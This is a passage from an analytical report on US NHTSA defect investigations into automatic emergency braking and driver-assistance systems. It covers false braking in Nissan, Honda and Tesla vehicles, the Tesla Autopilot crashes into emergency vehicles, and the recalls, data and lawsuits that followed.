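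The evaluation covered 553,860 vehicles, so there was about one complaint for every 660 cars. NHTSA had used a population of 674,742 when it reviewed the petition, which would make the rate one in 800. Both figures probably understate how many cars had braked falsely, because many owners never complain.

Nissan had meanwhile dropped the restrictive terms. Two weeks before the evaluation opened, its *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Voluntary Service Campaign* (2019) told dealers to offer the update free to every owner, whatever the age of the car and whether or not it had ever braked falsely. The campaign covered 583,175 vehicles. The bulletin instructed dealers to answer "No" if a customer asked whether this was a safety recall. It also said that drivers could always override the system by pressing the accelerator, yet it told dealers to answer "No" if owners asked whether they could do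 anything to mitigate the condition.

If Nissan had issued a recall, federal law would have barred dealers from delivering affected new cars until they had fixed them, and Nissan would have had to report to NHTSA how many cars it had repaired. In this campaign, Nissan did not stop sales, but it told dealers to update the 200 affected cars they had in stock and kept NHTSA informed.

### What triggered the Rogue's brakes

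Nissan gave its fullest account of the fault in its *Response to PE19-010* (June 2020). It reported that every incident it had investigated was tied to a specific location, typically a certain kind of railway crossing or a low structure over the road, which the system had mistaken for an obstacle in the car's path. Engineers used the features of each place to improve the software. Owners who sued Nissan said the fault also occurred in parking garages.

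These places fit the known weaknesses of radar, because a low steel bridge or the rails at a crossing can look like a stopped vehicle on radar. Nissan's letter to owners mentions radar but no camera that might have corrected the error.

Nissan denied that the fault posed an unreasonable risk to safety. It argued that its design limited the consequences of a false activation:

- The system warned the driver by sight and sound and increased the braking force progressively.
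- Above 25 mph it limited how hard the car could brake.
- It released the brakes once it no longer detected the target, so most events were short and cost the car little speed.
- The driver could cancel the braking with the accelerator or the steering wheel.

The limit above 25 mph is the most revealing of these because it shows how one manufacturer chose between the two faults. It makes false braking on a highway milder, but it also weakens AEB in a real emergency at the same speed. The 2016 voluntary commitment did not discourage this choice, because its tests went no faster than 25 mph. The updated NCAP tests make that choice much harder, because a car must stop from 50 mph without touching the target.

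Nissan also disputed the crash reports. It knew of 30 incidents in which an owner alleged a minor collision, and it had inspected 11 of the cars. It found that AEB might have braked around the time of the crash in four of them, and found no evidence that it had in the other seven. If the same proportion held for the cars that nobody inspected, about 11 of the 30 crashes would have involved AEB. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and Nissan, which was under investigation, did the inspections. Still, complaints can overstate the number of crashes involving AEB, while false activations are undercounted because some owners don't report them.

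By June 2020 dealers had updated about 291,000 cars, or 56 per cent of those in the campaign. Nissan reported that owners of updated cars complained significantly less often, but did not publish the rates. The 2019 campaign covered only cars built up to 1 October 2018, but by March 2021 the dealer instructions in Nissan's *False Activation of AEB, FEB, or FCW* (2021) also covered newer Rogues, up to model year 2020.

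### An investigation without a result

When NHTSA granted the petition, Jason Levine, director of the Center for Auto Safety (2019), said the investigation should not delay action by Nissan. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a list compiled from agency data, still listed the investigation, PE19-010, as open in April 2026, more than six and a half years after it began. NHTSA has not published a result, upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis or announced a recall.

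In November 2024 the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned a Tennessee federal judge's decision to let drivers sue Nissan in ten class actions, one for each of ten states. The suits covered the Rogue, Rogue Sport, Altima and Kicks, from various model years between 2017 and 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *Nissan Persuades Appeals Court to Decertify Brake Defect Class Actions* (2024). Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that some drivers may never have experienced sudden braking or sought a repair (Claims Journal, 2024). The panel also faulted the trial judge for not dealing with software updates that may have fixed some of the cars, according to Muyskens's *Nissan Automatic Brake Classes Dismantled By 6th Circ* (2024). It sent the case back, and the drivers could still offer new evidence for a class action.

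Members of a class action must share a common question, and Nissan's successive software versions made that harder to show. The ruling did not decide whether the Rogue's brakes were defective.

### Honda's Accord and CR-V

Honda calls its AEB the Collision Mitigation Braking System. By February 2022 ODI had received 278 complaints that it had braked with nothing in the vehicle's path, 107 about the Accord and 171 about the CR-V. Some owners alleged large losses of speed, and six alleged a collision with minor injuries. On 21 February the office opened an investigation, PE22-003, covering an estimated 1,732,000 vehicles (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2022).

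In April 2024 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA24-002, and added model years 2020 to 2022, which raised the number of vehicles to about 3 million. By then complaints had risen to 2,876, according to Carrier Management (2024). NHTSA had received 1,294 of them, and the rest came from Honda's records and other reports. NHTSA also investigated the Honda Insight and Passport. It upgraded that case in January 2025 and described it in *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025).

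| Case | Vehicles | Complaints or reports | Alleged crashes | Alleged injury incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue and Rogue Sport, PE19-010 (2019) | 553,860 | 843 | 14 | 5 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V, PE22-003 (2022) | 1,732,000 | 278 | 6 | 6 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V, EA24-002 (2024) | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, EA25-002 (2025) | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 2 or 3 |

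The 2022 row counts only complaints made to ODI, while the others include the manufacturer's records, so the rise from 278 to 2,876 is weak evidence that the fault was becoming more common. The wider range of model years and the publicity around the case would also have raised the total. The Accord and CR-V drew about one report per 1,000 vehicles, fewer than the Rogue (one per 660) or the Insight and Passport (one per 620). These rates depend on how long the cars had been on the road and how thoroughly each company searched its files, and the differences are too small to show whose system was better.

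Honda told NHTSA that some customers possibly had an "inadequate understanding" of the system and its limitations, and it gave the same answer about the Insight and Passport. That may well be true of some complaints. A car can brake because a vehicle ahead seems about to cross its path, and a driver who expected that vehicle to clear the lane will regard the braking as false.

NHTSA countered Honda's reply by pointing to the many owners who reported that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. The failure to reproduce it proves little. Nissan traced its false activations to particular crossings and bridges, and a dealer who drives the car around the block will not pass the place where it braked. If the braking was normal, the question is whether the system's normal behaviour is safe, and helping drivers understand it better does not protect the person in the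 car behind.

### What NHTSA asked Honda

An engineering analysis needs more evidence than complaints. On 18 July 2024, when it had 1,397 reports, ODI sent Honda NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024). For each incident, ODI asked for the stored record of the braking event nearest in time and mileage, if the car had kept one, including the speed at which braking began and ended, its duration and its greatest force. Honda also had to state whether AEB had started the braking and, if not, which system had, so that ODI could distinguish false AEB activation from hard braking by ACC.

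The agency also asked about location, including whether the car had been near an overpass or a steel construction plate. (The US standard will use such a plate in one of its tests for false activation.) Other questions were about misaligned sensors and interference from other cars' radars.

ODI asked Honda for any requirement it had set for the rate of false positives, and for the system's receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of real threats a system detects against the share of harmless situations in which it reacts, as its sensitivity changes. An investigator can use it to see whether a manufacturer could have reduced false activations without missing many more emergencies, or whether it had already reached the limit of its sensors.

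ODI also asked whether drivers must take their foot fully off the accelerator before pressing it to override the brakes. Manufacturers rely on this override as a safeguard, but on an open road the driver's foot is usually already on the pedal. If the system ignores a pedal that is already held down, the driver has to lift off and press again while the car slows and the traffic behind gets closer.

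Honda faced a penalty of up to $27,168 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $135.8 million, if it did not answer fully. It gathered its data in August 2024, but it claimed confidentiality for the key answers, and the published version is largely blacked out. The public therefore knows the number of complaints but not the false-activation rate needed to interpret it.

NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can demand a recall. As far as the public record shows, the agency had not closed EA24-002 or announced a recall by early December 2026, almost five years after it first opened the case. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, a page on CarComplaints.com, still listed the Insight and Passport case as pending, without a recall, in December 2025.

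### Why the main danger comes from behind

When a car brakes for nothing, the danger is that the vehicle behind will hit it. The driver behind cannot anticipate the braking as they might if they saw a queue or a red light ahead. When NHTSA opened the Honda case, it gave increased exposure to rear-end impacts as the hazard. The Indianapolis television station WTHR reported complaints from some Rogue owners that a system meant to prevent front-end collisions was putting them at risk of rear-end ones.

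How great the risk is depends mostly on how much speed the car loses. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed, and the one in front brakes and loses a speed of Δv before it releases the brakes. The driver behind reacts t seconds later and then brakes in exactly the same way. The second car repeats the first car's slowdown with a delay of t, so the gap between them shrinks by

Δv × t

If the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 6.7 metres when the car ahead loses 10 mph, and by 42 metres when it brakes from 62 mph to a stop. A driver following one second behind at 62 mph has a gap of about 28 metres, which is enough for the 10 mph loss but far too little for the full stop. If that driver is distracted and takes three seconds to react, a loss of 21 mph is enough to cause a collision. A loaded lorry needs more room because it cannot brake as hard as the car ahead.

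This supports part of Nissan's defence. A system that brakes gently at speed and releases within a second will rarely cause a crash, even if it often brakes for nothing. Two systems with the same rate of false activations can therefore pose very different risks, which explains why ODI asked Honda for the speed at the start and end of each event.

The complaints show that sudden braking can also hurt people without a collision. In the Accord and CR-V case there were 93 alleged injury incidents but only 47 alleged crashes, so at least 46 of the injury incidents involved no reported crash. Braking alone can throw occupants against their seat belts but is unlikely to kill anyone wearing one, whereas a lorry hitting the car from behind can kill them.

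Such crashes are also hard to find in the statistics, because police usually blame the driver behind and their report may not mention that the car ahead braked by itself. The counts of 14 crashes in the Nissan case and 47 in the Honda case are therefore uncertain. They include some crashes that had nothing to do with AEB and leave out others that were never reported to NHTSA.

### How AEB can be defective when no standard requires it

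The Safety Act requires carmakers to recall vehicles with a safety defect, whether or not any standard covers the defective part. A carmaker does not have to fit AEB, but if it does, the system must not create an unreasonable risk. NHTSA made this explicit in September 2016 in enforcement guidance on automated safety technologies, which treated software as equipment subject to its defect powers.

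Without a standard to test a car against, NHTSA has to argue that it is defective from its record on the road. The leading case, *United States v. General Motors* (1975), concerned wheels that broke on pickup trucks. The federal appeals court in Washington held that a vehicle is defective if a significant number of failures occur in normal use. The number has to be more than trivial but need not be a large share of the vehicles, and the government does not have to identify the engineering cause. Whether the number is significant depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts, and how important the part is to safe driving.

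Nissan's 2020 reply allows a rough comparison of this kind because NHTSA had also asked for figures on the Sentra, a saloon. The table counts each car once, even if its owner complained more than once.

| Model | Vehicles made | Vehicles with a complaint | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue, 2017–2020 | 899,592 | 960 | 107 |
| Rogue Sport, 2017–2020 | 196,029 | 90 | 46 |
| Sentra, 2018–2019 | 408,155 | 39 | 10 |

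Rogue owners complained roughly eleven times as often as Sentra owners. Some of the difference could be because the oldest Rogues had been on the road a year longer, and because Nissan had written to Rogue owners about the problem, which would have prompted some to report it. But these are unlikely to account for a factor of eleven, and the comparison suggests that cars could have AEB without this much false braking.

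The real disagreement between Nissan and the Center for Auto Safety was over whether the risk is unreasonable. In a 1977 case about steering parts that snapped in old Cadillacs, the same appeals court found an unreasonable risk although few people had been hurt, because a driver who cannot steer is in obvious danger. Brief, unneeded braking that the driver can cancel is a weaker case for finding unreasonable risk. NHTSA took the same view of the 695,000 Teslas it had investigated over unexpected braking, and closed that evaluation in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

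The argument that a system prevents far more crashes than it causes is a poor defence if the manufacturer can remove the fault and keep the benefit. Nissan told NHTSA that its new software recognised targets better without reducing the system's original performance. If so, the old software exposed drivers to a risk with no compensating benefit.

Nissan answered that manufacturers will update software more and more often, and that an update meant to refine a system does not by itself warrant a recall. This argument has some merit, because companies would have a reason to release fewer improvements if each one counted as an admission of a defect. But if a company may call any repair a refinement, it can avoid a recall whenever the repair is a software update.

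NHTSA can order a recall, but it must first make an initial decision, hear from the manufacturer, reach a final decision and be ready to defend it in court. In practice it relies on manufacturers to recall cars voluntarily, often while an investigation is under way. Nissan's campaign made it harder for NHTSA to press for a recall, because each updated car reduced the risk that a recall would address.

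### Three recalls

Other manufacturers did recall cars over AEB.

| Recall | Fault | US vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazda3, December 2019 | AEB could detect an obstacle that was not there and apply the brakes | About 35,000, model years 2019 and 2020 | Software update |
| Volvo, March 2020 | AEB might not detect an object and so fail to brake | About 121,000, model years 2019 and 2020 | Software update at a dealer |
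| Tesla 21V-846, October 2021 | A new software version caused false collision warnings and braking | 11,704 | Software update over the air |

The Mazda3 had essentially the same fault as the Rogue, but Mazda treated it as a safety defect and Nissan did not. Under the Act, the manufacturer decides first whether a defect is related to safety. The law did not change between September 2019, when NHTSA opened the Nissan evaluation, and December, when Mazda announced its recall. Nissan's decision affected about 16 times as many cars as Mazda's.

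Volvo recalled more than 700,000 cars worldwide because their AEB might not brake as it should. Press reports at the time said the Danish motoring organisation FDM had discovered the fault while testing an XC60. The recall shows how a failure to brake can count as a defect. A driver whose AEB does not act is no worse off than one without AEB, except that the driver may have come to rely on it, so the natural test is whether the system works as the manufacturer designed it to. A system designed to filter out stationary vehicles at highway speed would be much harder to challenge on this ground.

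Tesla's recall was the fastest. On 23 October 2021 the company sent selected customers version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system they were testing. By the next morning owners were reporting collision warnings and sudden braking for no reason. A communication fault between two computer chips had made the software misjudge the speed of other vehicles. Tesla stopped the release and temporarily switched off forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking on affected cars. It sent out a corrected version on 25 October and knew of no crashes or injuries.

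Tesla filed the recall a few days later, when nearly all the cars already had the correction. In a letter about Autopilot and parked emergency vehicles earlier that month, NHTSA had told the company that a manufacturer must file a recall if it uses an over-the-air update to mitigate a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. By that reasoning, Nissan's update would have required a recall too, if the Rogue's false braking was such a defect. NHTSA has been considering that question since 2019.

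## The Tesla phantom braking investigation, 2022 to 2026

NHTSA's defects office, ODI, opened a preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in the Tesla Model 3 and Model Y on 16 February 2022, less than four months after Tesla recalled a faulty test version of its Full Self-Driving software (recall 21V-846). ODI closed the case, PE22-002, at that first stage on 29 June 2026 without a recall.

Tesla owners described much the same experience as Nissan and Honda owners, but ODI concluded that a different system was braking the cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the two-page summary that closed the case, describes the fault as "separate and distinct" from AEB. The fault occurred only while the driver was using Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (Tesla's name for ACC), Autopilot (which adds steering) or Full Self-Driving (FSD, which also handles turns and junctions under the driver's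 supervision). AEB, by contrast, sounds and displays a warning when it brakes.

### How the case grew and narrowed

ODI opened the case after receiving 354 complaints in nine months, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022). Owners reported that their cars braked hard at highway speed, at random and without warning, often several times in one drive. None reported a crash. ODI first estimated that the case covered 416,000 cars from model years 2021 and 2022. The figure had risen to 695,000 by the time the case closed, partly because Tesla was still building 2022 models when it began.

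| Date | Total complaints to NHTSA |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 |
| 16 February 2022 (opening) | 354 in the opening summary, 314 in the closing one |
| 4 May 2022 | 758 |
| 29 June 2026 (closing) | 1,182 |

NHTSA has not explained why it gives two figures for the opening day. The opening summary lists 354 complaints by number, so that figure is better documented. ODI may later have dropped some as duplicates or irrelevant.

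At first ODI defined the alleged defect broadly. In a letter to Tesla on 4 May 2022, it included false collision warnings, unnecessary emergency braking and missed emergency braking (NHTSA, 2022). For each incident, it asked for any video, the object the car had detected, and much the same braking data as it later sought from Honda. It also asked how far each car had travelled with the driver-assistance features on, which investigators need to calculate an incident rate.

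A second letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), no longer covered missed emergency braking and covered AEB only "as relevant". It mentioned an internal Tesla investigation that had classified 148 recorded clips as false-positive slowdowns. ODI asked how hard and for how long the car had braked in each clip.

Tesla needed two more months to answer NHTSA's information request because its staff had to review recordings by hand, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE22002-02* (2024). When it replied, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked material confidential "in perpetuity". In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that competitors could use the material to improve their own software and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. The closing summary contains no measurements from the 148 clips.

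It is hard to tell from a complaint whether AEB played any part. One of the 354 original complaints, which the website VehicleFlaws reprints as *NHTSA Complaint #11450616*, came from a Model 3 owner whose car regularly sounded an alert and braked hard under cruise control, mostly when a large van or lorry was approaching in the opposite lane. In its summary, ODI treats a warning as the sign of an AEB intervention. But the alert may have been a collision warning that sounded while cruise control did the braking, and only the car's data could show which system braked.

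### How hard the cars braked

A typical complaint described a car at highway speed slowing by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in its lane.

| Speed lost | Over 1 second | Over 2 seconds | Over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 0.46 g | 0.23 g | 0.15 g |
| 20 mph | 0.91 g | 0.46 g | 0.30 g |

The decelerations range from 0.15 g, which passengers would notice, to 0.91 g, which is close to the most that tyres can manage on a dry road. Few events are likely to have combined the largest loss of speed with the shortest time. The figures also rest on drivers' estimates, and frightened drivers may overstate how much speed they lost and how quickly. One Model Y owner told NHTSA that the car had slowed from 80 to 69 mph in less than a second, according to FenderBender's *NHTSA Requests Tesla Response by June 20 on 'Phantom Braking'*. That would be more than 0.5 g,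 and the owner described being thrown forward and almost losing control.

ODI found that the cars did not stop completely or leave their lane, and that drivers typically cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator. Some early news reports had made the problem sound worse. CBS News' *NHTSA receives over 750 complaints of Tesla vehicles braking for no reason* described cars that had "suddenly stopped" on the road.

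By the formula from the previous section, if the Tesla slows by 20 mph, the gap behind it shrinks by 13 metres when the following driver reacts in 1.5 seconds, and by 27 metres when the driver is distracted and takes three seconds. At 70 mph, a car one second behind has a gap of 31 metres and stays clear in both cases. A car half a second behind has about 16 metres, so it would hit the Tesla if its driver took three seconds.

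Most of these events would not cause a collision, though some could. ODI wrote that the braking had not reduced the distance to the following vehicle enough to lead to one. That outcome in the reported events depended partly on the driver behind.

### Shadows and the removal of radar

During a 2016 investigation, Tesla told NHTSA that its cars used both radar and cameras to decide when to warn the driver or apply AEB. In mid-2021, Tesla began building the Model 3 and Model Y without radar, relying on cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision.

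ODI found that Tesla's complaint and field data showed "some behavior that aligned with" the change. Many owners said the braking happened on fast, sunlit roads with shadows on them. This fits a camera problem, because a shadow can look like a dark object in an image but returns no radar echo. A system that needs both sensors to agree would not brake for a shadow, while a system with only cameras has to tell shadows from objects using the images. ODI had already asked Tesla in May 2022 how it had tested its software against shadow patterns and glare on the horizon.

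Removing radar should also have prevented some false braking, such as the kind that affected the Nissan Rogue at railway crossings and under low structures. Tesla may therefore have replaced one source of needless braking with another, and it is not obvious from the physics alone which is worse.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is older than Tesla's removal of radar. An Illinois lawsuit concerns a 2020 Model 3 that Tesla had advertised as having radar, and it cites a press report on leaked Tesla files that include complaints of unexpected braking dating back to 2015. These are allegations, and the leaked complaints may describe several different faults. Still, they make it unlikely that the loss of radar explains all of Tesla's unexpected braking, although it could explain the surge in late 2021.

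Model year 2021 includes cars built with radar and cars built without it, because Tesla dropped radar partway through. ODI had asked Tesla for every car's build date, hardware version and distance covered with the system on. With those data, it could have directly compared the rate of phantom braking per mile in the two groups. NHTSA has not published such a comparison.

Cameras can also miss real hazards. From October 2024 to March 2026, ODI ran a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million Teslas, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It examined whether FSD detects when poor visibility has degraded its view and warns the driver.

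### Did the software updates work?

Tesla released two updates aimed at unexpected braking, version 2022.4.5.1 in February 2022 and version 2022.4.5.17 in March. The total number of complaints more than doubled between 16 February and 4 May, although many of the new ones may have described braking from before the updates.

The number of reports later fell. ODI counted 45 incidents reported in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before it closed the investigation. This decline and the absence of collisions were among its main reasons for closing the case.

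NHTSA received about five complaints a day between the end of 2021 and 4 May 2022, and about two a week over the next four years. The fall is so steep that the braking very probably became rarer or milder, but the complaint counts are not a reliable measure of how much, because they also depend on publicity. ODI acknowledged that complaints rose around public events, including recall 21V-846, the opening of its own case and press coverage. According to Electrek (2022), a news site that covers electric vehicles, the Washington Post published a widely read report on phantom braking in February 2022, shortly before ODI opened the investigation.

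Publicity can prompt owners to report old incidents all at once, leaving fewer to report later. Owners can also get used to the braking, avoid cruise control on certain roads, or sell the car. Some may give up because Tesla tells them the behaviour is expected. In *NHTSA Complaint #11604996*, the owner of a 2022 Model 3 quoted a reply in which Tesla pointed to the owner's manual, which warns that the car may occasionally brake "when not required". The owner had asked what Tesla was doing to improve this, and reported getting no answer.

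The investigation also counted only 2021 and 2022 cars. ODI asked Tesla in 2024 for data on 2023 and 2024 models as a comparison group, but the closing summary gives no results for them. In a May 2024 email that NHTSA published as *Another TESLA Phantom Braking Complaint* (2024), an owner wrote that a 2023 Model Y braked for nothing "fairly regularly" under cruise control. In *NHTSA Complaint #11606236*, the owner of a 2024 Model 3 described sudden, severe braking on a sunny, lightly travelled interstate with no vehicles ahead. Two reports cannot show how common the fault was, but they suggest the 2022 updates had not eliminated it.

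### What 25,900 reports can show

The closing summary lists 1,182 complaints to ODI and 25,731 reports from Tesla, a total of 25,900 after removing duplicates. It also gives a count of 3,547 individual cars. If that count covers all the reports, these cars averaged about seven reports each, and only one car in 196 had any.

That is a rate of 510 cars per 100,000, nearly five times the 107 per 100,000 that Nissan reported for the Rogue. The comparison is loose because companies record complaints differently, and because the Tesla figures concern features that drivers may use for hours at a time on highways, whereas AEB should rarely act. But by this measure the Tesla problem was at least as widespread as one that NHTSA has kept under investigation since 2019.

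The Tesla case differed from the Nissan case and the larger Honda case in that ODI identified no crashes, either in the 1,182 complaints it received or in Tesla's records. In both of the other cases, about one complaint in 60 alleged a crash. At that rate, the complaints to ODI alone would have included about 20 such allegations.

The absence of crashes in the reports is the best evidence for ODI's decision. An owner whose car has been hit from behind has more reason to complain than one who only had a scare, so crashes should be over-represented in the complaints. If the reports were independent, finding no crashes in 25,900 of them would make a true rate above one in about 8,600 unlikely, by the same statistics that set the test distance for false activations. Many reports came from the same cars, so the real upper limit is higher. The evidence also depends on Tesla having recognised and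 recorded any crash, and outsiders cannot check its files.

A Tesla owner can avoid this braking by not using cruise control. That makes the fault less dangerous, but the owner still cannot safely use a feature that came with the car. The owner who quoted Tesla's reply asked for a way to turn off the traffic-aware function until Tesla solved the problem.

ODI closed the case because of a "low demonstrated hazard". It weighed the harm that had come to light and did not publish an estimate of how often phantom braking occurred. NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists, and that it could act again if circumstances changed.

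### Lawsuits and criticism

The closure appears to have drawn little public criticism. Reuters reported it on 2 July without quoting any critic. Two weeks before ODI closed the case, Senator Markey's office (2026) sent NHTSA a letter about "dangerous gaps" in its data on automated driving, but the letter concerned Tesla's safety claims for FSD.

Owners have instead gone to court, where they don't have to prove that the braking is an unreasonable risk to safety. Joshua Santiago, who bought a used 2020 Model 3 in February 2021, filed a proposed class action in Illinois in March 2023. He alleged that false collision warnings, often followed by braking, had twice put him in danger of being hit from behind. He also alleged that Tesla's insurance business counted the false warnings as unsafe driving and charged him more.

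In November 2024, in *Santiago v. Tesla, Inc.*, Judge Georgia Alexakis of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois allowed one claim to proceed, that Tesla had deceived buyers by concealing a fault it knew about. She dismissed the warranty claim because Santiago had not told Tesla about the problem with his own car before suing. She also rejected his argument that Tesla had lied in advertising that the car "prevents potential collisions", because a system that sometimes brakes for nothing can still prevent real collisions. She found too little support for the insurance claim but allowed him to try again. At this stage a judge must assume that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling does not show that Tesla's cars were defective.

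A larger case is under way in Australia's Federal Court. The law firm JGA Saddler filed it in February 2025 for buyers of Model 3 and Model Y cars built from 2021 with Tesla Vision, according to pv magazine Australia's *Tesla hit with class action around phantom braking* (2025). It also covers battery range and Tesla's promises about self-driving. Unlike ODI, the claimants blame AEB itself, which they say engages abruptly when it should not. One owner alleges that a lorry nearly hit the back of a Model 3 after the car braked on a highway, according to *Tesla owners in Australia join class action for phantom braking* (2025). About 10,000 owners had registered their interest by June 2025.

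Tesla denies that it misrepresents its cars. In May 2026 Justice Tom Thawley called it "gobsmacking" that the company had produced only 2,000 documents in eight months (Kaye, 2026, *Australian judge criticises Tesla for 'gobsmacking' slow progress in class action lawsuit*). Tesla's lawyer replied that the defence had reviewed about 100,000 documents by hand and had about 75,000 left. On 1 September, CNA's *Australian judge floats giving court-appointed expert access to Tesla's engineering systems* (2026) reported that the judge might give an independent expert access to the company's internal engineering platforms. The expert might be able to establish which system braked the cars, and how often.

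## Tesla Autopilot and the crashes into parked emergency vehicles

While some Tesla owners were complaining that their cars braked for nothing, NHTSA was investigating Teslas that did not stop for vehicles in their lane. From January 2018 onward, cars using Autopilot ran into police cars, other emergency vehicles and roadworks trucks stopped on highways. In December 2023 the investigation led to a recall of just over two million cars, covering every model Tesla had equipped with Autopilot for the US. The recall changed how Autopilot monitors the driver, but not how the car detects obstacles.

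### The Florida crash and the limits of AEB in 2016

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, an articulated lorry turned left across a highway in front of a 2015 Tesla Model S on Autopilot. The car hit the side of the trailer and went underneath it, which sheared off the roof and killed the driver. AEB neither warned the driver nor braked, and the driver did not brake or steer. The day was clear and dry, and NHTSA calculated that the driver should have been able to see the lorry for at least seven seconds. The driver had set the cruise control to 74 mph. At that speed, a car covers about 230 metres in seven seconds and can stop in about 70 metres when braking at 0.8 g.

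NHTSA investigated 43,781 Teslas (PE16-007) and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. According to its closing report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), carmakers had designed AEB up to model year 2016 to prevent rear-end collisions, and it could not reliably handle vehicles crossing the road. The Tesla braked only if its radar and camera data agreed. Its camera software had learned to recognise vehicles from pictures of their rear ends, and its radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, so neither was suited to detecting the side of a trailer crossing the road.

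ODI surveyed a dozen other carmakers and several suppliers, and none reported a system designed to brake for crossing traffic. On a test track, the Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a crossing target. An industry research project had concluded in 2011 that braking for crossing vehicles was hard to achieve without more false activations. NHTSA was therefore judging AEB by what the industry could do at the time, and by that standard Tesla's system was not defective.

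NHTSA also concluded that Tesla had considered misuse of Autopilot, including by drivers who stop paying attention or fall asleep, and that its precautions appeared to have dealt with the risk. The car checked for small turning forces on the steering wheel, which show that a hand is holding it. If it detected none for a certain time, it displayed a warning. It sounded a chime 15 seconds later and a more insistent chime 10 seconds after that, then began to slow down after another five seconds. From September 2016, a driver who kept ignoring the warnings lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

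The NTSB was more critical of the design. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, it attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to the Tesla driver's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage from driving for a long time. It made recommendations to NHTSA, the Department of Transportation and six makers of Level 2 systems, including Tesla. NHTSA reached a similar conclusion about Autopilot in 2024.

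### The investigation of 2021

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, on 13 August 2021, covering an estimated 765,000 Teslas. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists eleven crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas struck vehicles at the scene of an earlier incident. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes with emergency lights, flares, traffic cones or an illuminated arrow board. In every crash, the Tesla was using Autopilot or Traffic-Aware Cruise Control as it approached.

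Radar and cameras both have difficulty detecting vehicles stopped in the road at night, but Tesla's cars could detect some of them. According to NHTSA's 2017 report, Tesla had designed its system to brake for stationary objects in the car's path while cruise control was on. NHTSA has never published an explanation of why the system did not prevent these crashes.

In late September 2021 Tesla sent out a software update to help its cars detect emergency lights in the dark. Flashing lights can alert the system to a hazard even when the camera cannot make out the vehicle. Morris (2021) reported in *Fortune* that Tesla did not issue a recall for the update. In a letter of 12 October, NHTSA (2021) asked Tesla for more information and told it when an over-the-air update requires a recall.

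### Sixteen crashes in detail

On 8 June 2022 ODI upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, and raised the estimated number of cars to 830,000. It dropped one of the original eleven crashes, because the Tesla had hit a car parked out of traffic with its lights off, and added six. Some of these involved trucks fitted with a crash cushion to protect road workers. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) gives the results for the sixteen crashes that remained:

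- Forward collision warning sounded immediately before impact in most of them.
- AEB intervened in about half.
- On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact.
- Where video existed, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds.

All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways, the roads for which Tesla designed Autopilot's steering. At 70 mph a car covers about 250 metres in eight seconds. Braking at 0.8 g, it needs 62 metres to stop, so full braking has to begin about two seconds before the car would hit the obstacle. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react therefore needs about 3.5 seconds. In a typical crash, a driver watching the road would have had more than twice that.

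Autopilot gave up control too late for the driver to prevent the crash. A car travelling at 70 mph that starts braking at 0.8 g when it is one second from an obstacle still hits it at about 49 mph, and most drivers would not react that quickly. The late handover does not keep such crashes out of NHTSA's data, because the Standing General Order's reporting rule covers systems that were in use at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash.

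ODI looked only at crashes, so the AEB figure does not mean that Tesla's AEB fails half the time. If AEB had stopped a Tesla short of a police car, the event would not be on the list. ODI has not published how much AEB slowed the car in each crash, so outsiders cannot tell whether it braked hard or only slightly.

### From missed vehicles to inattentive drivers

ODI had detailed data on driver behaviour for eleven of the sixteen crashes. None of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, though all eleven cars had registered hands on the wheel. Nine of the cars had given no reminder to pay attention before the final minute, and four had given none during the last stretch of Autopilot use. The drivers appeared to be passing Tesla's attention check, but it measured force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while looking at a phone.

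ODI found a similar pattern in a wider group. It reviewed 191 crashes, excluded 85 because they had outside causes or too little evidence, and examined the other 106. In about half of these, the main factor appeared to be that the driver intervened too late, ineffectively or not at all. In about a quarter, the main factor appeared to be that the driver was using Autopilot where Tesla's manual warned of limitations, such as on ordinary roads or in rain, snow or ice. Detailed logs existed for 43 of the 106 crashes, and in 37 of those 43 the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second.

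The original investigation had covered both object detection and driver engagement, but the upgrade made driver engagement the main subject. NHTSA argued that a driver's misuse of a system does not rule out a defect, particularly when the system's design makes that misuse foreseeable. In 2017 it had cited the same principle, from the 1975 General Motors case, but concluded that Tesla had done enough.

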